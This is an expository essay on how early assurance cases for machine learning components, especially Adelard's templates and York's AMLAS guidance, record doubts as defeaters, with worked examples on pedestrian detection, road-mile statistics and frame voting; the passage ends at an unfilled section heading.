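# Defeaters in early assurance arguments for machine learning components

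## Assurance cases, defeaters and the difficulty of machine learning

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The property is usually acceptable safety, in which case engineers also call the argument a safety case. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning in such an argument. A machine learning component is software that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Between 2019 and 2021 several groups, mainly the London consultancy Adelard and the University of York, made the first attempts to write assurance cases for machine learning components in vehicles, drones and medical systems. Of these early works, only Adelard's report *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021),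 uses the word "defeater" systematically. The others describe many of the same doubts under other names, so calling those doubts defeaters is an interpretation.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the practice of writing such cases to the 1970s, when the "structured safety case" first required developers to argue how a system's design and its tests combine to make it safe. In the 1990s engineers began to organise the argument around explicit claims. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, requires a case to contain a top-level claim, systematic argumentation, and the underlying evidence and explicit assumptions. It doesn't set requirements for their quality, so a developer can meet the standard with a poor argument.

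### A camera at a crossing

Suppose a driverless shuttle has a camera component that must detect pedestrians at a particular crossing. The claim is "the component detects every pedestrian on the crossing". The evidence is a test report: the developers collected 10,000 images of the crossing, people marked the pedestrians in each one, and the component found every marked pedestrian. The report covers only those images, so the case needs an argument to connect it to the claim. The argument is that the images resemble what the camera will see in use, so the component should also succeed at the crossing.

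Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), Adelard's notation, represents an assurance case as a tree of claims. Argument steps connect the claims to one another and, at the bottom, to evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, uses much the same tree but calls the claims goals and the argument steps strategies. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out York's process for machine learning, which uses GSN.

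CAE allows five kinds of argument step, and the shuttle has a use for each:

- Concretion makes a claim more precise, as when "every pedestrian" becomes "every person within 30 metres".
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for instance one for day and one for night.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, such as the tested copy of the software for the installed copy.
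- Calculation derives a value, such as a miss rate from counts of misses.
- Evidence incorporation attaches the test report to the claim it directly supports.

Any of these steps may need a side claim to justify it. The step from the images to the crossing needs a side claim such as "the test images cover the conditions in which the shuttle will run". In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of the diagrams for brevity, but warn that they would have to be stated and justified in a real case. Much of the doubt about a learned component concerns these side claims.

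### Defeasible reasoning and the three kinds of defeater

The argument about the crossing is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion for now but may stop doing so when new information arrives. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the term for cases such as an agreement that meets the usual definition of a contract but is not one because of some special circumstance. Roderick Chisholm brought the term into epistemology, the study of knowledge, and John Pollock developed the idea into a theory of reasons and their defeaters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*.

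Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains the idea with swans. Someone who has seen many white swans has a reason to believe that all swans are white. If that person then sees a black swan in Australia, they must give up the conclusion but none of the premises, since the earlier swans were white. In a deductive argument, by contrast, anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise.

The black swan is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. Pollock's other kind is the undercutting defeater, a reason to think that the premises do not secure the conclusion in the case at hand. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. Suppose an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then says Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's report but gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may be right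 by accident. His report now counts for little, and because it was the only objection to the original belief, that belief regains its standing.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University brought this scheme into safety engineering. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), they added a third kind of defeater to Pollock's two, the undermining defeater, which they took from the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken. An undermining defeater is a reason to think that the evidence is unreliable. All three kinds can apply to the shuttle's case.

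During a trial run, the shuttle's log records a woman on the crossing but no detection. This rebuts the claim that the component detects every pedestrian. If the developers had claimed only that it detects 99 pedestrians in 100, one miss would not rebut the claim, and a critic would need enough logged crossings to estimate the detection rate.

Next, an auditor finds that the people who marked the test images missed pedestrians standing in shadow. This undermines the evidence, because the perfect score covered only marked pedestrians and so does not show that the component found everyone in the images. The component may still be excellent, but the report is no longer a reason to think so.

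Finally, the developers turn out to have taken all 10,000 images in daylight. Even if every label is right and every score accurate, the result is little evidence of how the system performs at night. This undercuts the inference from the test results to performance at the crossing. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the general rule that success in testing implies that the system works, unless the tests missed important conditions.

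The three defeaters need different repairs. The miss requires a better component or a weaker claim, the bad labels require relabelling, and the daylight images require new tests or a shuttle that stops at dusk. The Adelard templates name only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby had used the same two types a year earlier, but they interpreted undercutting broadly, to include any evidence too weak or too loosely connected to justify the confidence a claim needs. Wrong labels and daylight-only tests then both count as undercutting, so the type of defeater no longer indicates which repair to make.

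Goodenough and his co-authors developed a method based on defeaters and later called it eliminative argumentation. Its principle, which goes back to Francis Bacon, is that confidence in a claim should grow only as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply the method to the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. They find six reasons for doubt at the lowest level of the argument and can eliminate four. One of the remaining two is that the people in the user trials may not have been typical users. They write their confidence as 4|6, "four out of six", and insist that this is neither a fraction nor a probability that the claim is true. In this method, a successful test adds confidence only if it removes a particular doubt.

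The tally gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one, and a team that searches less thoroughly will have fewer doubts left over. Goodenough and colleagues place little importance on the total. They are more interested in the list of unresolved doubts, because a reviewer can read it and decide whether those doubts matter.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI International proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020 as a stricter way to write assurance cases. They worried mainly about confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. A team that writes a safety case sets out to show that its system is safe. Outside review is the usual safeguard against this bias, but it tends to happen late and rarely.

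In many assurance cases, the subclaims merely suggest the claim above them. As part of the remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby want the subclaims to entail that claim wherever possible. If a case argues that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with hazards A, B and C, it needs a side claim that there are no other hazards, and evidence for that side claim. Where nobody can yet supply a side claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder that reads "something missing here", so that the gap stays visible. The stricter form leaves the doubt in place but states it explicitly, so that someone can challenge it.

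Evidence gets similar treatment. It should favour the claim over the claim's negation, and not merely be compatible with the claim. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true with how likely it would be if *c* were false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

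Strong evidence gives a value near 1, useless evidence a value near 0, and counterevidence a negative value. Suppose *c* is the claim that the camera component works at all hours, and its negation is that the component fails after dark. A perfect score on daylight images might have a probability of 0.9 if *c* is true and 0.8 if it is false, since the test includes no night images. The measure is then about 0.06. If night images were added, a component that fails after dark would hardly ever score perfectly. Replacing 0.8 with 0.05 raises the measure to about 0.89. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against using numbers at all. The measure is useful because applying it requires asking what a bad component would have scored.

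They are also wary of quantifying confidence in the case as a whole. They cite Graydon and Holloway's review of twelve proposals for calculating confidence in an assurance case, each of which gave implausible results after small changes to its authors' own examples. Their own fallback is the deliberately pessimistic bound that the doubt in a claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its subclaims. Twenty subclaims with 1% doubt each can therefore leave 20% doubt in the top claim.

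The other part of the remedy is an explicit search for defeaters, which Bloomfield and Rushby liken to the search for hazards in safety engineering. The developers record each defeater they find and what they did about it. A separate team may also write a countercase, an argument that the system is not safe, to look for objections the developers would never have raised. The search ends when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will still remain, but the developers must know about them and have decided to accept them.

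*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the current formulation, which is more exact than any available when the 2019–2021 cases were written. A reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. The defeater is only a doubt until someone investigates it, but it affects the argument immediately. If a reviewer attaches "the images show only daylight" to the side claim about the shuttle's test conditions, that side claim becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case.

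If investigation shows that a third of the images were taken at night, the defeater is refuted and stays in the file as a comment for the next person who has the same worry. If all the images are from daylight, the defeater is sustained, and the developers must change the case or the shuttle, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk that they judge small enough. A sustained defeater normally leaves its target "unsupported" rather than "false", because a gap in the tests does not show that the component fails at night. The exception is an exact defeater, which states the precise negation of a claim, so that refuting one proves the other. Eliminative argumentation fits into Assurance 2.0 through exact defeaters.

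These rules determine how a recorded doubt affects a case, but they don't help anyone find the doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues leave systematic search to a separate document. Engineers also disagree about whether defeaters belong in the finished case. The same report quotes a colleague, Shankar, who holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate".

### Why machine learning strained ordinary cases

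Bloomfield and Rushby write that existing assurance cases had served traditional systems well, but that they had seen such cases "floundering" over autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They offer this as an observation, without a worked example. The reasons can be inferred from how machine learning components are developed.

In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. If the brakes must engage when an obstacle signal arrives, some function does that, and the reviewer can read it. The camera component has no line of code for detecting a pedestrian with an umbrella. Its response depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusted to fit the example images, and no single setting corresponds to a requirement.

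Running all of a program's code in tests is weaker evidence for a neural network than for conventional software. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues discuss a small program with four blocks of code and a type of error so gross that running a block once always reveals it. One successful test runs three of the blocks and so removes three of the four reasons to suspect such an error. A typical image-recognition network performs the same arithmetic on every picture, so a single test image can run all of its code, but the developers will have learned almost nothing about whether it detects pedestrians.

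Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like to a camera in every posture, coat and weather, which is a large part of why developers use machine learning for the task. The training images take the place of the missing specification. An assurance case for conventional software can argue that the software meets its specification and, separately, that the specification is right. For the camera component, both arguments depend on the choice of images and the labels people gave them. The most important doubts are therefore whether the inputs in use differ from those in training and testing (distribution shift), whether the data are adequate, and whether the written requirements, data and metrics capture what people want from the component.

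An assurance case for a learned component can also become outdated. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) points out that developers usually complete the case before deployment, based on assumptions about the environment and the system's behaviour. A component that keeps learning or adapting in operation can invalidate a case that a regulator has already accepted. For example, retraining the shuttle's camera component on new images can change its behaviour on pedestrians it used to detect, and the old test report does not cover the retrained version.

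## How Adelard wrote doubts into the argument

Adelard first used an assurance case for a self-driving vehicle to find which claims nobody could yet support. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, drafted an outline case in CAE for an experimental vehicle that combined off-the-shelf parts such as image-recognition software and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The outline runs from claims about the vehicle and its social setting down to claims about single components, including the learned model. They worked down the outline to list the claims a full case would need, then worked up from existing tests and analyses to see what these could support. They recorded a gap wherever the evidence fell short of the claims.

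Bloomfield and colleagues report gaps in requirements, in security, and in verification and validation, which check that a system meets its requirements and that the requirements are right. Requirements are hard to set because developers build the vehicle first as a platform for trials and only later as a product, and how far people need to trust it depends on its eventual use. A fleet that a city relies on for transport must meet stricter requirements than a demonstrator, so a team that hasn't decided which it is building can't work out how safe the vehicle must be. The team could discover its requirements along the way, but the researchers warn that it may end up with a design that doesn't scale or that nobody can deploy. Security has a similar problem because developers tend to get the functions working first and add protection later.

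As for verification, they judged mathematical proofs about neural networks too immature to support claims about a vehicle's behaviour, and turned to the ordinary code around the network. They applied static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, to YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a common open-source program for detecting objects in images. They found several kinds of error:

- The program leaked memory. It opened files without closing them and failed to free temporary storage, which could cause crashes or corrupt data.
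- It made many unchecked calls to the function that frees memory. These could load incorrect but plausible weights, the numerical settings that training produces, into the network.
- The training code contained possible divisions by zero, which could crash the program if a vehicle went on learning in use.

Wrong weights are the most troubling of these faults for an assurance case because they are harder to notice than a crash. A network with plausible but incorrect weights keeps reporting pedestrians, while the test report describes a network with the correct weights. In CAE terms, the fault undermines the substitution step, in which the tested copy of the software stands in for the installed copy. This looks like an undercutting defeater, though that label is an interpretation, since Bloomfield and colleagues wrote of "sources of doubt" in 2019.

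### The golf cart

The 2019 work was part of TIGARS, a project Adelard ran with City, University of London, two Japanese universities and the company Witz. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), the project's collected notes, gives a fuller account of the code analysis. An early version of the project's test vehicle, a golf cart, used YOLO to help control its speed. The analysis tool also found that two parts of a webcam demonstration could use the same stored image at once. If a vehicle used that code for detection, a corrupted image could make it miss an object or report one that wasn't there.

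Bloomfield and colleagues had not yet traced which errors affected detection, and they named that as the next step. Their analysis therefore gives reasons to distrust the supporting code, but no example of a wrong detection that the code caused. They explain that tracing is hard because a corrupted list of numbers in a neural network may change the output a great deal or not at all, depending on how sensitive the network is to those numbers. In a conventional program, an engineer can usually see what the list was for.

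The tests of the golf cart raised a different kind of doubt. The team ran the cart on rollers in a small laboratory, facing a panel printed with the back of a car. Bloomfield and colleagues report in the second part of the notes that YOLO often labelled the whole panel a "bed", probably because of the white space around the printed car. It also labelled some nearby equipment a "fridge". Neither the low detection rate nor the "bed" labels had appeared in the project's virtual simulator. The simulator also processed only about 57 seconds of driving data per minute, and its timing varied from run to run, so the team couldn't repeat a test exactly.

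They concluded that the results might not be trustworthy even when they came out as expected, which is an undermining defeater in Goodenough and colleagues' scheme. To fix this, they considered deleting "bed" from the possible outputs and taking the network's next-best answer, which was often "car". The cart would then pass the test, but nobody would know what else the network mislabels against a strange background.

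The overview of the method in the TIGARS notes, an early version of Assurance 2.0, includes the explicit use of undercutting and rebutting defeaters, but it doesn't list any for the golf cart.

### The pattern in the 2021 templates

The lists came a year later, in the templates that Adelard wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind a surveillance drone and a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass. They describe the templates as scaffolding, because the user is supposed to do the thinking and can't just fill in the system's name, as in a template for a will.

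Their way of recording doubt is a small piece of argument that an engineer can attach anywhere in a case. It works as follows for the shuttle at the crossing:

1. The engineer states a claim together with a confidence, *c*1. The claim might be that the camera component detects at least 99 pedestrians in 100, with 95% confidence. That figure covers only the luck of the draw in choosing the test images.
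2. The engineer lists the other reasons for doubt. The images may show only daylight, or people may have labelled them badly. Each doubt gets its own node in the diagram, with a link that reads "defeats", and together they add a further doubt, *d*.
3. A calculation step combines *c*1 and *d* into a new confidence, *c*2, in the same claim.
4. A side claim justifies this way of combining them. The list of doubts needs a justification of its own, for instance that a panel of qualified people drew it up.

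The calculation in step 3 often involves no arithmetic. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculus of confidence "very much a research topic" and expect that engineers will often work on each doubt until they judge it insignificant. Then *c*2 effectively equals *c*1, and the engineers may just describe it as "adequate".

This makes the pattern usable, but doubts that a reviewer considers insignificant individually can still add up to a serious one, as they do under Bloomfield and Rushby's pessimistic bound.

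Answering a doubt may lead to a new claim in the case, require only new evidence, or show that the doubt does not apply. In their template for system updates, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding a doubt that no longer matters but keeping it as a record of how the case developed.

### The two workshops

To fill the lists, Adelard held two workshops in 2020 where participants brainstormed objections to the draft arguments. The June workshop covered requirements for autonomous systems, and the July workshop covered sensors and the separate checks that monitor them. The participants came from Adelard, the Ministry of Defence, Dstl and industry, and included specialists in autonomous systems from the United States and Germany.

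The resulting table for requirements has 18 defeaters, each with possible answers. Some are specific and worrying, such as that a human who must review the machine's decisions may be swayed by them, or that it may be impossible to identify every hazardous event. Others, such as "contractual issues" and a shortage of expertise among requirements engineers, are closer to ordinary project risks, and it is hard to say which claim they defeat. The answers vary just as much. "Agile development", in which a team revises its requirements as it goes, is a possible answer to four of the defeaters. If nobody can find a practicable way to control the risk from the learned component, the possible answers include not deploying the system.

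Bloomfield and colleagues report that every defeater from the workshops already had a place in the overall case, and they take this as some assurance that its structure is sound. This is weak support, because the participants were criticising arguments Adelard had shown them, and people in that position mostly raise doubts about what they can see.

### Traceability, worked through

In the templates, a system's safety requirements are good enough if they are well-defined, complete and valid. A well-defined requirement must, among other things, be traceable, meaning that an engineer can follow it from the need behind it to the part of the design that meets it, and then to the tests that check it. An objection raised at the June workshop was that tracing requirements this way may be difficult for a learned component, and Bloomfield and colleagues use this objection to show how the pattern works.

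The defeater "traceability of requirements to ML is unclear" attaches to the claim that the requirements are well-defined. Suppose the shuttle's requirements say the component must detect pedestrians carrying umbrellas. The engineers can point to umbrellas in the training and test images, but not to a part of the network that detects pedestrians carrying them. They can therefore show that the component detected each such pedestrian in the test, but not that it detects them in general.

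One answer is more testing. If the engineers draw 300 new images of pedestrians with umbrellas at random from footage of the crossing and the component misses none, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 such pedestrians. It may still miss one in 200, and if the footage contains no snow, the engineers learn little about how it handles umbrellas in snow.

The other answer is to narrow the claim. The requirement could cover detection only within 15 metres and in daylight, and the shuttle would slow down or stay in the depot otherwise. This makes the claim easier to support but the shuttle less useful. Bloomfield and colleagues insist that the person who formally accepts the risk must be told about such limits, as must the users, for instance through training.

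Neither answer makes the network traceable. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often reduce a defeater's effect without removing it, or change the case so that it matters less, and that this "needs careful consideration and management". Their own diagrams make that management harder than it should be. They say they aim to convert every defeater into an ordinary claim with evidence beneath it, and for brevity they leave out any further claims about how much doubt remains, so someone who sees only the finished diagram could easily think the problem had gone away. The template for updates handles this better because it keeps the doubt in the diagram as an open defeater where new tests may not be enough to show that a retrained component still works.

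### Confidence from road miles

The templates do include a calculation for failure rates on the road. The simplest version uses only the test drive. Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability *p* of failing on each mile, independently of the other miles. The probability that it completes *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers must drive so far without a failure that a vehicle with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

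Showing a rate of one failure in 10,000 miles therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free miles, which is feasible. (The umbrella test uses the same rule, with images in place of miles.) For one death in 100 million miles, it takes about 300 million, and a single failure raises the total. The TIGARS notes quote an estimate that fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety by driving alone.

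Engineers usually know something about a vehicle before it goes on the road, and Bayesian inference lets them count that knowledge. Following Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, Bloomfield and colleagues treat the probability of failure per mile as an unknown quantity *X*. A prior distribution *F* describes what the engineers believe about *X* before the test. After *k* failures in *n* miles, their confidence that the rate is at most *p* becomes

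Pr(*X* ≤ *p* | *k*, *n*) = ∫₀ᵖ *x*ᵏ(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ d*F*(*x*) / ∫₀¹ *x*ᵏ(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ d*F*(*x*)

The expression *x*ᵏ(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ measures how well a failure rate *x* fits the test record. The top integral adds this up over the acceptable rates, weighting each rate by the prior, and the bottom integral does the same over all rates.

Nobody knows the whole of *F*. An engineer might be able to say only that the rate is below *ε* with probability *θ* and can't be lower than the rate of mechanical breakdowns. Infinitely many priors fit that description, and the conservative method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence.

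When the test has no failures and *p* is larger than *ε*, that worst prior is easy to find. It puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε*, the worst of the good rates, and all the rest just above *p*, where a bad vehicle is hardest to expose. The confidence is then

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose *ε* is one failure in 10,000 miles and the engineers want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 5,000. Without a prior, they need about 15,000 miles without a failure. They need about 7,500 if they start out 90% sure that the rate is below *ε*, and about 51,000 if they start out only 10% sure. The last figure is higher than with no prior because the method uses the least favorable prior consistent with their stated belief.

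So a great deal depends on *θ*, which has to come from the rest of the assurance case (the quality of the data, the training process and the earlier tests). The defeaters challenge those same parts. The templates give no rule for turning a list of answered and partly answered doubts into a value for *θ*. A team that optimistically sets *θ* at 90% halves its test programme without making the vehicle safer.

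The inference from miles driven holds only if the vehicle ran the same software version throughout, and developers may update an autonomous vehicle often. For conventional software, engineers can sometimes model how reliability changes between versions, although they would still need some road testing of each one. Bloomfield and colleagues think that carrying data over to a new version is probably infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain well enough how it differs from the old one.

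Real road data are also less informative than the formula assumes. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each disengagement, in which a human driver takes over. Bloomfield and colleagues use 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles to derive a sample claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. They give the rate for ordinary American vehicles as about two crashes per million miles in one passage and 4.7 in another. The bound is so loose partly because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Simulations by Google's Waymo suggested that about one in five driver-initiated disengagements would have.

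Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) attempted a fuller quantification in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They note that an earlier Bayesian method combined knowledge about components with road data but didn't explain where to get that knowledge, and they set out to supply it. They estimate the probability that a classifier, a component that sorts inputs into categories, will mislabel a randomly chosen input. The estimate combines how often the classifier mislabels slightly altered versions of an input with the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input arises in use.

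A simplified example with two kinds of input shows why the operational profile matters. If the shuttle's component errs on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images, and 10% of its images are taken at night, its overall error rate is about 0.6%. If the operator extends the evening service and the share of night images rises to 30%, the error rate rises to about 1.6%, even though the software hasn't changed. Dong and colleagues use small regions around individual inputs instead of two broad classes, and they tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Their error estimate provides a basis for the prior, but the operational profile is itself an estimate that someone can challenge. They suggest monitoring such estimates continuously during operation.

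### Whether the list is complete

Every version of the method depends on somebody having thought of the right doubts. In the traceability example, the list of doubts is justified on the grounds that suitably qualified and experienced people produced it in a review. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who lacks confidence in the reviewers will also lack confidence in their list. The case could then include an argument that the reviewers were competent, but that argument would have its own list of defeaters, which would also need justifying. They describe the same regress with evidence, remarking in a diagram that it "could get horribly recursive", because evidence that a test report is trustworthy must itself be trustworthy.

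The templates advise stopping before the extra argument becomes disproportionate. This is reasonable, since every argument has to stop somewhere, but the completeness of the list of defeaters then depends on the qualifications of the people who wrote it. Experienced people can all miss the same defeaters, especially for a technology with little operating history. The templates mention a countercase as one partial remedy, but leave a detailed process for finding defeaters systematically to further research.

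Later work has made the search for defeaters less dependent on who takes part. Usman Gohar and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), reviewed twenty years of literature and sorted defeaters into seven broad categories. A panel can go through the categories and see where it has raised no doubts. This helps it find kinds of doubt that engineers have met before, but it can't rule out that a new technology has brought a new kind.

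When Adelard published the final version in February 2021, nobody had yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle. Doing so would have tested their lists better than a workshop, because engineers would have seen which doubts they had missed once the vehicle was running. Bloomfield and colleagues reported favourable feedback from reviewers and gave such an application as their next step.

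## How AMLAS builds the case for a component

AMLAS, from the University of York, gives developers an argument written in advance, whereas Adelard collected doubts and attached them to arguments. Hawkins and colleagues published AMLAS in the same month as the final Adelard templates. It divides work on a machine learning component into six stages, each of which ends with a pattern, a GSN diagram of claims with placeholders. Developers replace the placeholders with their own requirements, data and test results, and the completed patterns together form the component's safety case.

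AMLAS covers one component at a time and applies mainly to offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle or medical system must supply the safety requirements and decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The six stages

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
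| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them | The model requirements are valid, and the model meets them |
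| 3. Data | Model requirements | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification; a log of how the team produced them | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Model requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The development of the model was sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model; its requirements; verification data | Results of independent tests or proofs; a log of methods | The model meets each requirement on inputs absent from its development |
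| 6. Deployment | The model; system requirements and descriptions; operating scenarios | Results of tests in the whole system; a log of erroneous behaviour | The component still meets its safety requirements once installed and in use |

Developers often have to go back a stage. For example, if internal tests show that the model fails more often in bright sunlight, the team may return to stage 3 and collect more sunlit images. Hawkins and colleagues note that developers can rarely tell from a failed test how to change a learned model.

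Stages 2 and 5 contain the main argument. Stage 2 ends with the claim that the model meets each requirement, and stage 5 supports that claim with tests or proofs. Separate arguments about data and learning attach to the main argument at what GSN calls assurance claim points, which are black squares in the diagram that mark where a reader needs further grounds for confidence.

Arguing about data separately from verification suits the training data, because a model trained on poor images may still pass a good test. It suits the verification data less well, because wrong labels would undermine the test results. The data pattern covers the labels and the verification pattern covers the results, so a reviewer has to follow the link between the two to see the problem.

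### From 50 metres to five pixels

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the early stages with a pedestrian detector. The stage 1 requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing "in their correct position" when the vehicle is 50 metres from the crossing. This requirement is not specific to machine learning and could apply equally to a radar.

Stage 2 turns the safety requirement into something developers can measure. The detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each pedestrian in the image. One version of the requirement allows this box to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. A further refinement gives two performance requirements. The detector must place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position in each video frame, and it must identify the presence of any person in the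 defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. To meet the robustness requirements, it must also work in all expected lighting and whatever the person's pose.

Each translation can go wrong. The distance five pixels represent on the road depends on the camera and how far away the pedestrian is. For a camera with an image 752 pixels wide and a 45-degree view, five pixels are about 28 centimetres at 50 metres but less than 6 centimetres at 10 metres. A new lens would therefore change what the requirement means, even if its wording stayed the same.

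Accuracy is also ambiguous. If 95% of the test images show an empty crossing, a detector that never reports anybody is 95% accurate. For this kind of reason, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. They give 0.93 only as an example and don't derive it from an acceptable risk.

They suggest that either experts review the translated requirements or engineers simulate a system that only just meets them and check whether it behaves safely. The simulation is more demanding because someone has to decide which 7% of answers the simulated detector gets wrong. This choice matters because a car may cope with errors scattered among many pedestrians but still hit a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame.

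### Where doubt enters

The text of the 2021 guidance doesn't use the word "defeater", but it leaves room for doubt in several places.

The top of the case states the assumption that the system engineers gave the component the right safety requirements. AMLAS leaves this assumption to the safety case for the whole system. Elsewhere, the patterns contain justifications, which are boxes where the developers explain a choice, such as why they relied on tests rather than proofs. A reviewer may disagree with a justification, but the pattern has no place to record the disagreement or what came of it.

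The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They must hide the data from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to handle those particular images without fixing the wider fault. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle using high beam on a foggy, rainy, icy day while another approaches on the wrong side of the road, a combination that ordinary development data would hardly ever include. This search resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed, but it targets the model rather than the argument. A score on deliberately difficult images does not show how often the detector will fail in everyday use. Estimating that requires an operational profile like the one Dong and colleagues used.

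The verification pattern also contains two claims that the guidance states but doesn't develop. Claim G5.6 is that the test platform sufficiently represents the platform on which the component will run. Differences between platforms can matter a great deal. The detector on Adelard's golf cart, for example, labelled a printed car a "bed" in the laboratory but not in the simulator. Claim G5.8, which applies when developers use mathematical proof, is that the formal model in the proof behaves like the learned one and that the proof's assumptions hold. A doubt about either claim would be an undercutting defeater.

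A sound proof can still be nearly useless. Hawkins and colleagues mention proofs that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Such proofs are little help in judging how the network performs in rain.

Stage 6 adds the log of erroneous behaviour. The developers predict what wrong inputs the model may receive and what wrong outputs it may produce, and they update the log as the system runs. They must then argue that the system will detect each kind of error and respond acceptably. The log is the closest thing in AMLAS to Adelard's lists, but it records faults in behaviour rather than weaknesses in the argument. For example, a detector's failure to find people in shadow belongs in the log, but the labellers' failure to mark those people in the test images does not, even though it may be the reason nobody knows about the detector's fault.

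### Voting over frames

One stage 6 example shows what an explicit defeater could add. A pedestrian detector has to be 80% accurate but can't achieve this in every frame. The system therefore takes the majority result from several consecutive frames, which Hawkins and colleagues write compensates for a possible error in any single image.

Suppose that the detector is right 80% of the time on each frame and that the system votes over five frames (both simplifications, since the guidance gives no number of frames). If errors in different frames are independent, the probability that at least three of the five results are right is

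10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.942

The vote would cut the error rate from 20% to about 6% if errors in different frames were independent. But at ten frames per second, five frames span half a second, during which the pedestrian's coat, the light and the background barely change. Whatever caused the detector to miss the person in the first frame will probably still be there in the fifth. If the errors are fully correlated, all five frames are right or wrong together, and the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single frame.

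The truth is likely to lie between these extremes. Suppose the detector always misses one pedestrian in ten, and misses each of the others in one frame out of nine, independently from frame to frame. It is still right 80% of the time overall, but the five-frame vote is now right only about 89% of the time. Adding frames can't raise this above 90%, because the detector always misses the other 10% of pedestrians.

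In AMLAS, the developers could enter "misses pedestrians in some frames" in the log, give voting across frames as the response, and treat the problem as resolved. Under Adelard's pattern, a reviewer could attach the defeater "errors in successive frames may be correlated" to the claim that voting compensates for the misses. This undercuts the step from accuracy on single frames to accuracy of the vote. To test the defeater, the team should group the test frames by pedestrian and count how often misses come in runs. If the misses are scattered, the team has refuted the defeater. If they come in runs, the team must weaken its claim about the vote or add a sensor that fails in different circumstances.

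Another remedy in the guidance is to ignore the brief disappearance of a pedestrian the system has already identified, since people don't vanish. This helps when a parked van hides someone for a few frames, but not when the detector missed the person from the start.

### SMIRK, an independent trial

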